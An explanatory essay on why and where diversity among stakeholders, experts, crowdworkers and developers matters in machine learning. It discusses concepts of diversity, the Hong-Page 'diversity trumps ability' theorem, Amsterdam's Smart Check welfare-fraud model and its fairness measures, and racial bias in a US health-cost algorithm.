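# Where the diversity of stakeholders, experts, crowdworkers and developers matters in building and using machine learning systems

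## The lifecycle, the people in it and the meanings of diversity

A machine learning system is a computer program that extracts its rules from examples. With enough records of past loans it can estimate whether a new applicant will repay, and with enough annotated X-rays it can pick out signs of disease. People choose those examples and decide what the system should predict, what counts as a right answer, which errors matter most and what happens to someone who gets a bad score. Researchers, companies and public bodies often propose more diversity among these people as a remedy for biased or harmful systems. Stinson and Vlaad (2024) complain in *A feeling for the algorithm* that people who propose this seldom explain what diversity is or how it would solve the problem.

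Someone who calls for diversity in machine learning may mean that people from different groups judge the same case differently, that a more varied group builds a better system, or that the people a system affects deserve a part in decisions about it, whatever this does to the quality of the result. Each claim needs its own support. If two groups of raters disagree about which remarks are offensive, it does not follow that a mixed group would be more accurate. Similarly, a borrower's claim to be heard does not depend on whether it would lower a lending system's error rate.

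### A loan model in six stages

Suppose a lender wants a model to predict default, the failure to repay a loan. The work has six stages: problem formulation, data collection, labelling, development, evaluation and deployment. Papers divide this lifecycle in different ways. *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (Zowghi and da Rimini, 2023) uses three phases (before, during and after development), while *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) follows a system from how the problem is framed to how the system affects society. In practice the stages overlap, and a team can have to start again after a bad test result.

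Four kinds of people make the decisions. Stakeholders have an interest in the system. Here they include the lender's managers and, above all, the applicants it will score. Domain experts know the field, and here they are credit officers or debt counsellors. Crowdworkers are paid through an online platform or a contractor to label data or judge outputs, and they usually have no specialist credentials. Developers design, program and train the system.

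The first stage is problem formulation, in which the lender's managers decide what the system is for, what it should predict and what will follow from a prediction. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga contrast two uses of calculations that might be almost identical. A university can predict which students will default on their loans to offer them academic support early. A peer-to-peer lender can predict default to deter it by shaming borrowers with public replies on their social network. Managers and borrowers are both stakeholders at this stage, but normally only the managers take part, perhaps with a credit officer to advise them.

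Next the lender gathers training data, the examples from which the model will learn. Here they are past loans, with each borrower's income, debts and payment history. Developers usually pull the records, but a domain expert may know things about them that the developers don't, such as that one branch entered household income while the others entered personal income. The records also leave out applicants the lender turned away, because they have no repayment history, so the model learns only from people whom earlier loan officers approved.

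Every example then needs a label, the answer that the system learns to predict. Here the label is "defaulted" or "repaid". Even with repayment records, somebody, probably a credit specialist, has to decide which label fits a borrower who fell 90 days behind and later paid in full. If the lender also wants to use what applicants wrote about the purpose of the loan, it may pay crowdworkers to sort thousands of short texts into categories. In many other systems, all the labels come from human judgement. Developers often call such labels "ground truth", but Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that they carry the noise, disagreements and biases of the people who assigned them.

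Developers do most of the work in the development stage, because it requires technical training. They choose the type of model, which information it may use and the quantity to minimize during training.

In evaluation, developers test the model on loans that were not used to train it. Suppose there are 1,000 of these, of which 100 ended in default. The model flags 150 borrowers as likely defaulters, of whom 70 defaulted and 80 repaid (false positives). It also misses 30 borrowers who defaulted (false negatives). The model is therefore right about 890 of the 1,000 loans, an accuracy of 89%. A model that flagged nobody would be useless to the lender but 90% accurate, so the lender needs another measure. The choice of measure depends on how a wrongful refusal compares with a bad loan. A rejected applicant and a shareholder will weigh those two errors differently, and a developer has no technical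 means of deciding between them.

Once the system is deployed, loan officers see the scores and may follow or override them. Managers set the score above which the lender refuses a loan. Zowghi and da Rimini recommend giving people who use a system a safe and accessible way to report harm, and having somebody watch for new groups of users whom the system may treat differently from those it was built for.

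Distinguishing the four roles helps avoid the common shortcut of treating diversity in one role as a substitute for diversity in another. For example, a lender might hire developers from poor neighbourhoods and conclude that this counts as consulting poor borrowers. Zowghi and da Rimini favour diverse teams but warn against asking team members to stand in for affected groups, whose members disagree among themselves.

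### Three meanings of diversity

Diversity always concerns some attribute. Sociocultural diversity is variety in attributes such as gender, ethnicity, age, class, nationality or language, while cognitive diversity is variety in knowledge, skills and ways of approaching a task. But two people can agree on the attribute, look at the same group and still disagree about whether it is diverse. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the 2017 Vaisakhi festival in Vancouver, a harvest and New Year celebration with about 50,000 visitors, most of them Sikhs. The crowd was not religiously diverse in the sense that almost everyone belonged to one religion. It was diverse in the sense that the main Sikh sects of North America were there in proportion, and also in the sense that most of the crowd, unlike most Canadians,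 were not Christians.

Steel and colleagues draw three concepts from these answers, and Fazelpour and De-Arteaga carry them over to machine learning.

Under the *egalitarian* concept, a group is diverse to the extent that it includes different categories of people in equal shares. Its rationale is equal participation and the hope that an even spread of perspectives will expose assumptions that nobody in a uniform group would question.

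Under the *representative* concept, a group is diverse to the extent that its make-up matches that of a chosen reference population. The usual justification is democratic legitimacy, but representation can also serve accuracy. For example, a journalist who gives climate scientists and climate sceptics equal time misreports the state of scientific opinion.

Under the *normic* concept, a group is diverse to the extent that it departs from the socially dominant category. Its advocates appeal to social justice, and some add that people at the margins of an institution can come to understand its workings better than those who benefit from it.

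An example adapted from Fazelpour and De-Arteaga shows how much the three meanings of diversity can differ. A population has four ethnic categories with shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and the first is socially dominant. The example compares two teams.

| | Population | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the four categories (%) | 40 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 20 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 20 / 60 |
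| Blau's index (egalitarian) | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Distance from the population (representative) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share outside the dominant category (normic) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Blau's index, the most common measure of egalitarian diversity, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the categories. It equals the probability that two people drawn at random from the team, with replacement, belong to different categories. With four categories, it can be at most 0.75. Team A's index is 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0) = 0.56. Team B has the same shares in a different order, so its index is also 0.56, because the index doesn't depend on which category is large.

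The table measures the representative concept of diversity by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the team's shares and the population's. Team A has 20 points too many in the first category and 20 too few in the fourth, which gives (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. Team B is 40 points short in the first category and 40 points over in the fourth, which gives 0.4. A lower distance means a closer match, so team A is more representative. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest in their 2021 preprint that team B might be, but this is a mistake, because team B leaves out the largest category and has three times the population's share of the fourth. Their larger point still holds. If the fourth category is one that society has long shut out of important decisions, team B is more diverse in some settings, though neither Blau's index nor the distance from the population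 shows this.

Under the normic concept, a team drawn entirely from one marginalized category is as diverse as possible, even though it is completely uniform under the egalitarian concept. The normic concept also makes sense of the phrase "a diverse candidate", which is meaningless if diversity is an even spread across a group. Under the representative concept, a group's diversity depends heavily on the reference population. Steel and colleagues imagine an engineering faculty whose share of women matches the share among recent engineering doctorates but is well below the share among undergraduates.

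Confusing the concepts leads to bad inferences. Steel and colleagues discuss a review of workplace studies that found added gender diversity brings more discord in mostly male settings than in balanced ones. The reviewers concluded that balance weakens the bad effects of diversity. If so, a few men joining an almost entirely female team should cause as much discord as a few women joining an almost entirely male one, but the studies could not show this. The discord might come from uniformity or from the numerical strength of a dominant group.

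The same confusion arises over training data. Suppose that 2% of the lender's customers belong to some minority. A representative sample of 10,000 loans will contain about 200 of theirs, perhaps too few for the model to predict their defaults as accurately as everyone else's. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that this is a conflict between fairness and representative diversity, and that it only matters if there was a good reason to want a representative sample. A developer might mistakenly report it as a conflict between fairness and diversity in general. An egalitarian sample, with equal numbers from each group, would ease the problem.

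### Two ways in which a varied group can do better work

Suppose the lender can choose between a varied project team and a uniform one. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish two mechanisms by which the varied team might do better work.

The first is complementary knowledge. On a hard task no single person has every relevant skill, and people of similar background tend to have the same gaps. For example, a debt counsellor may know that seasonal workers miss payments every winter and catch up in spring, while a developer knows that the model will treat three missed payments as a sign of default. Someone has to combine the two facts to see the flaw in the system. Sociocultural diversity helps in this way to the extent that it brings cognitive diversity, meaning that people from different backgrounds know different things about the task. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a study that found a positive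 effect of gender diversity on the quality of scientific teams' work, measured by citation counts. Citations reflect attention as well as quality, so the finding is suggestive at most.

The second mechanism is information elaboration, which is how a group draws out, examines and combines what its members know. A group can fail even when its members have all the facts it needs, because nobody mentions them. People take visible similarity as a sign of similar knowledge, so in a uniform group they may leave out a fact because they assume the others already know it. They are also less willing to dissent, more annoyed when a fellow member dissents, and more likely to accept what other members say without checking it. People in a mixed group expect differences, so they explain and check more. This can happen even when the members all know the same things.

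Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale tested the effect of social difference in an experiment described by the Kellogg School of Management (2009). They gave groups a problem to solve and added a newcomer to each about five minutes into the discussion. Some newcomers were socially close to the existing members and others were outsiders. Groups that received an outsider were more likely to solve the problem. The important factor was that the newcomer differed from the others in some way, and Phillips stressed that the benefit of diversity goes beyond the new ideas newcomers bring.

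Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that in the same research, more diverse groups felt more discomfort and more uncertainty about the task, even though their objective results were better. A manager who judged the groups by how the discussion felt would have preferred the less diverse ones, which did worse.

Information elaboration needs a group whose members talk to each other. A panel of physicians that meets to settle a diagnosis can gain from it, and so can a workshop of managers, credit officers and borrowers. Crowdworkers who each label texts alone cannot, so if their diversity improves the labels, it does so because they know or notice different things.

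### The "diversity trumps ability" theorem

There is also a famous mathematical argument for complementary knowledge, which Lu Hong and Scott Page published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). A brief to the US Supreme Court cited their result in support of diversity in the armed forces, and the University of California, Los Angeles, used it to support a diversity requirement.

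Hong and Page consider a finite set of possible solutions and a function V that gives each solution x a value. A problem solver is a rule φ that takes one solution and returns another, φ(x). They assume the following, some of it in so many words and some only implicitly:

- All solvers value solutions by the same V, which has a single maximum at x*.
- A solver never makes a solution worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and a second try by the same solver changes nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
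- No solver reaches x* from every starting point.
- For every x other than x*, at least one solver in the pool moves to a different solution.
- One solver has a higher average result than all the others.
- A group works in relay. Each member starts from the point where the previous one got stuck, and the group stops when nobody can move.
- The pool contains unlimited identical copies of each solver.

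One group consists of the N₁ best of N solvers drawn at random from the pool. The other consists of N₁ solvers drawn separately at random. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are values of N and N₁ for which the random group does better than the group of the best.

A small example from *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how this works. Let a, b, c and d be four versions of the loan model, and let three solvers each try to improve the version they receive.

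| Start | Value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual solver, averaging 0.75 over the four starting points, while the other two average about 0.69 each. But a group of copies of solver 1 does no better than solver 1 alone, because every copy that starts at a stops at b. Working in relay, solvers 1 and 2 get from a to b, then c, then d, and they average 1. Solvers 2 and 3 are weaker individually, but together they reach at least c from every start and average about 0.81. They do better than any number of copies of solver 1 because they get stuck in different places.

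In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson accepts that such examples exist but denies that they show anything significant. She first argues that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. If two solutions can have the same value, a solver may move from one to the other without improving, and a whole group may stall below the maximum. Assuming that no two solutions have equal value fixes this, but she argues that the theorem is then trivial. The assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together always find x* and that copies of a single solver sometimes fail, and the conclusion follows immediately.

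Thompson illustrates the role of the copies with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and solver 1 is the best. If you throw the die fifty times, the resulting group of fifty will almost certainly include all six solvers, with a chance below one in a thousand that any is missing. A group with all six always finds x*. If you instead throw the die 10,000 times and select the fifty best solvers from the results, you will almost certainly get fifty copies of solver 1. The random group wins because it contains the other five solvers as well as the best one.

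Page had used the theorem to argue that an employer choosing two hundred people from thousands of applicants should seek out difference and not simply rank them by a crude ability score. Thompson replies that applicants, unlike the algorithms in the theorem, do not come in identical copies. Ten copies of an algorithm for painting a house would paint one wall ten times, which ten people would be unlikely to do. Romaniega removes the copies, makes other conditions more realistic and proves a theorem of much the same form in which ability beats diversity. His theorem does not show that ability wins among real people either, but it does show that the choice of assumptions determines the result.

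The theorem's most doubtful assumption for machine learning is that everyone shares the same V. A lender who loses money on each default and an applicant who fears a wrongful refusal rank versions of the loan model differently. The theorem does not apply when stakeholders disagree about what would make a system better.

Hong and Page's computer simulation has held up better than their theorem, at least within its original setup. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated it. The simulation arranges 2,000 solutions in a ring and gives each a random value from 1 to 100. A solver is an ordered set of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (12, 4, 5). This one looks 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 4 places and 5 places, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps helps.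 There are 1,320 such solvers. Over 1,000 random landscapes, relay groups of the nine best individual solvers averaged 92.53, and relay groups of nine random solvers averaged 94.82. The random group did better in 97.6% of the runs. The best solvers on a given landscape tend to rely on the same few numbers, so they get stuck at the same points.

Thompson had reproduced the effect too, but she credited it to randomness, a well-known aid in algorithm design. The groups she built to have the highest possible diversity score did worse than the typical random group. Grim and colleagues attribute this to Hong and Page's score, which compares solvers position by position and so counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same three steps. When they instead chose groups to cover as many different steps as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones. This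 supports their explanation over Thompson's, because randomness cannot explain why deliberately chosen groups beat random ones.

Their other findings show that the result holds only within narrow limits. On a fully random landscape, the value of one solution is unrelated to the values of its neighbours, and a solver who excels on one landscape does no better than anyone else on the next. Few people would call such a lucky solver an expert. Grim and colleagues therefore made the landscapes smoother by setting random values only at intervals and drawing straight lines between them. Skill then began to carry over from one landscape to another. Once the average interval exceeded four places, the group of the best solvers scored higher than the random groups, though only slightly (0.760 against 0.756 at an interval of six). With a larger set of possible steps, the random groups scored higher again.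 As a rough rule, they do better when the longest available step is at least three times the interval.

Methods that work on one set of loans often work on the next, which suggests that building a loan model resembles a smooth landscape rather than a rugged one, but a simulation can't settle the question. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports another replication, is more critical. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. The modest but useful point that the best group need not consist of the best individuals still stands. That point is about diversity of methods, which Hong and Page themselves distinguish from diversity of gender or race. Extending it to gender or race requires evidence about the people and the task in question.

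### What studies of real teams find

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga read the meta-analyses of team diversity, which pool the results of many studies, as showing mixed overall effects, from positive to slightly negative. The average effects are tiny. Gugushvili, Fernandez and colleagues summarize a 2012 meta-analysis by van Dijk and others that used the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1. For subjective ratings of team performance, r was −0.05 for demographic diversity and 0.04 for job-related diversity, such as differences in occupational background. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in performance that goes along with diversity, which here is about a quarter of one per cent or less.

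The kind of measurement made a bigger difference. For ethnic diversity, r was −0.01 on objective measures, such as correct answers or financial results, and −0.14 on subjective ratings. Either the raters rated diverse teams lower for work that was about as good, or they saw faults that the objective measures missed. The first explanation fits the newcomer experiment, in which the groups with outsiders did better even though they felt worse.

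An average near zero can also result from two opposing effects that cancel out. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues tested this with 406 effects from 38,304 teams. They expected demographic diversity to help teams through information elaboration and hurt them through social categorization, which means sorting colleagues into "us" and "them". More diverse teams did show more social categorization.

Popular accounts of diversity tend to make stronger claims than the research does. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* traces the statistic that diverse teams make better decisions 87% of the time. The study behind it compared diverse teams with individuals, but many who repeat the figure leave that out, so it sounds like a comparison with uniform teams. The article also describes a newer meta-analysis of hundreds of studies, which contradicts both the claim that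 diversity always improves performance and the claim that it inherently harms a team.

The gains from diversity depend largely on the nature of the task. Varied knowledge is of little use if one person can do the job alone or if the job consists of prescribed steps, and it is more useful in complex and creative work. Within the lifecycle, it should therefore help more in problem formulation, where almost everything is still undecided, than in a narrow programming assignment where the data, the target and the measure of success are already fixed. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga consider one experiment of the second kind a poor test of team diversity because the engineers worked alone, with nobody to exchange information with, and had few choices to which they could apply their different knowledge.

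Gender diversity has a more positive effect in inclusive settings where power is fairly equal, and diversity in general is more likely to help where members are open to social differences and leaders support those in the minority. A laboratory session ends before discomfort can do much damage, but in a firm that lasts for years, the uncomfortable majority may also control hiring and promotion and can use them to make the group uniform again.

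Even good contributions may go unrewarded. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite an analysis of three decades of US doctoral dissertations, in which students from underrepresented groups were more likely than majority students to produce innovative work. But other scholars discounted their contributions, which were less likely to earn them academic posts. A lender that adds one debt counsellor to a team of developers is unlikely to benefit much if the developers decide which of the counsellor's objections count.

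## Problem formulation: Amsterdam's welfare-check model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a machine learning model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city asked a council of benefit recipients and their advocates for advice, and in March 2022 the council told the city to stop. The city changed some of the model's variables, tried the model on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. The council could advise on the design but did not get to decide whether the model was built.

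### The aim, the features and the labels

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes it to the enforcement department if it looks suspicious. Investigators can then request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to a city adviser's figures reported in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), by journalists from MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports.

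The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. In internal documents described in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, officials wrote that they hoped to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those they investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than human caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the motive was to keep people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much have to pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. One city document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

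Officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The city could have given the model a different task or used its predictions differently. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't search for people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The national benefits agency makes a prediction much like Amsterdam's but uses it to offer help. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the agency has used an algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. But the national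 audit office warned in 2025 that colleagues who look for abuse of benefits could read the advisers' notes.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each piece of information contributed to a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous welfare benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. The model flagged every application with a risk score above 0.56.

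The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. Caseworkers had picked these cases because they looked suspicious, so the data contained few ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that staff could interpret the label differently. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on such data would reproduce old biases. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one ethnic group, for example, the model could learn to do the same.

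### The advice to stop

The Participation Council (*Participatieraad*), which advised the city on work and income, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. At the end of 2021, the Smart Check team gave the council an in-depth presentation on the algorithm's purpose, data, variables and bias tests, according to the city's account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). The members were still not convinced after two more meetings. "We distrusted it from the start," one of them, Anke van der Vliet, later told the journalists.

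In its formal advice, the council objected to variables such as year of birth because it considered treating age as a sign of possible fraud discriminatory. It also called the algorithm disproportionate, arguing that the city would process a great deal of personal data to find very few irregularities. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. It also complained that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

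A developer can meet the objection about year of birth by deleting the variable, but no choice of variables fully answers the complaint about proportionality, which concerns whether the city should screen every applicant this way at all. The city acted on the first kind of criticism by reducing the number of variables, dropping age and taking more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. It kept its plan to build the model, and the council stopped taking part.

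Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefit system and feared another scandal. That may be true of some members, but the argument about proportionality depends on numbers that the city could have discussed with them. Openresearch.amsterdam later credited the council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm, although the council had advised against using it.

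Other advisers had approved the project: the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The elected city council heard about it only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the council, felt that officials were informing members rather than asking them to decide.

### Four measures of fairness

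In May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's advice, the city's analysts ran the first model and found heavy bias. They had used it to score applications from the previous year, and experts had rechecked the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later asked the city to run further tests and calculated four measures of the first model's fairness, all comparing Dutch with non-Dutch applicants.

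| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of those who gave no cause for investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

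The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by most of these measures. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so an advocate for Dutch applicants could cite their higher false discovery rate as evidence of bias against them.

The measures differ because they divide the same mistakes by different totals. Out of every 100 non-Dutch applicants in the data, the model flagged 53, and about 18 of those flags were wrong. That is a third of the 53 people flagged, but 44% of the 40 who gave no cause for investigation. Out of every 100 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 35, and about 14 of those flags were wrong. That is 40% of the 35 people flagged, but 26% of the 53 who gave no cause for investigation.

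The same figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones did give cause for investigation. Both rates are far above the 7% of applicants whom caseworkers normally flagged, so the figures can't describe applicants in general. They also depend on human judgement about which cases were worth investigating.

The city chose to equalize the false positive share. Its officials reasoned that groundless investigations harm people and that this burden should fall evenly on different groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions and neglected the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

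This is a reasonable choice, but it can leave people with correct applications at unequal risk of being flagged. Suppose the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch figure of 13.70%. Only about 40 in 100 non-Dutch applicants in the data gave no cause for investigation, so the model would still have flagged 34% of them, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants who gave no cause. To make that risk equal, the city would have had to lower the non-Dutch false positive share to 10.4%, and Dutch applicants as a group would then have borne more than an equal share of the wrongful investigations.

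In general, let *p* be the share of a group that gives cause for investigation, *r* its false positive rate and *w* its false positive share. Then *w* = *r*(1 − *p*). If *p* differs between two groups, they can't have both the same *w* and the same *r*, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

The city cannot settle by calculation which of these to equalize. An applicant who filled in every form correctly has most reason to care about *r*, while an organization that speaks for a whole community may care more about *w*. An investigator who wants to avoid pointless home visits will look at the false discovery rate. Someone who distrusts the labels may prefer to compare how often the model flags each group, because this is the only one of the four measures that doesn't depend on the labels. All four only compare groups, so a city could equalize the false positive share by wrongly investigating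 more Dutch people. That would not have satisfied a council that thought the whole scheme was disproportionate.

### Reweighting and the pilot

By the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

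In response, the developers reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted during training. Among the cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and they did the opposite among the other cases. The model had no information about nationality, but it could use features that were more common among non-Western applicants. Reweighting weakened the link in the training data between those features and the investigation-worthy label.

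Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The difference between men and women remained. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened. The gap between the false discovery rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also widened. De Zwart pointed out that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

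The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organizations do before introducing an algorithm. It found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's pattern.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, and Openresearch.amsterdam from April to August. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July and lists September as the end date.

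The accounts of the results also differ. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly more likely than caseworkers to pick out applications that warranted investigation. It also found that the bias had reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

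Lighthouse Reports gives more detail. Its figures come from the city's own tests, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. It was also difficult to compare the model fairly with the old method. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's.

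The excess of investigations probably arose because more than half of the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, which made a cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applications. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting had equalized the groups in past data, but this evidently did not carry over to new applicants.

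### The shutdown and what followed

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city council accepted the alderman's decision on 17 April 2024. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

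The work went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that the decision to stop was also a decision to return to this process. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. In a 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780*, the alderman announced a trial in which investigators would add random checks to those based on suspicion. The random checks could produce a sample of cases that were not selected for looking suspicious, which Smart Check's developers had lacked.

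The Participation Council no longer exists. The city council repealed the ordinance that had established it, on a proposal from December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city still states in Smart Check's Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry lists the model as out of use but gives no results from the pilot.

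Few public bodies have let outsiders examine their systems so closely. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, there is still little evidence about how such systems behave in use. It is therefore hard to know how typical Smart Check was.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Smart Check's labels depended on the opinions of city staff. Factual labels, such as a sum of money, can also mislead.

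Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They select patients using commercial algorithms, which by industry estimates score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these algorithms using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care without using race, and the hospital used the prediction as a measure of need. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme.

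The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust of the health system keep people from getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

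The researchers simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next two patients to be swapped were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. All three models predicted the various outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could not have used overall accuracy to choose a label. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

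It is unclear whether a more diverse team would have noticed the problem. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. A physician, or a patient who had struggled to get care, might have brought this up when the developers proposed cost as the label. But cost was the standard choice throughout the industry. The Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar ones. At least one of these organizations probably employed someone who knew about the gap in spending.

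An objection might also have failed. One aim of the programme was to save money, so a manager could have defended using cost even after hearing that it disadvantaged Black patients. Doctors made the final decisions about many patients but did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation based on the scores alone. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with health records, and a uniform team with the same data could have done the same. A diverse team might have been more likely to ask for that comparison, but nobody has compared teams to find out.

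### A food charity lets its stakeholders set the rule

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave stakeholders a much more direct role than Amsterdam did. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff had been choosing recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organizations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the staff's workload and spread the food more fairly. But sending more food to poorer areas can mean longer drives for volunteers, so someone had to decide how to balance the two.

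The researchers recruited 23 people from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two hypothetical recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each factor, so that a model of that participant could score any recipient. Participants could also set the weights themselves and then choose whichever of the two models represented them better.

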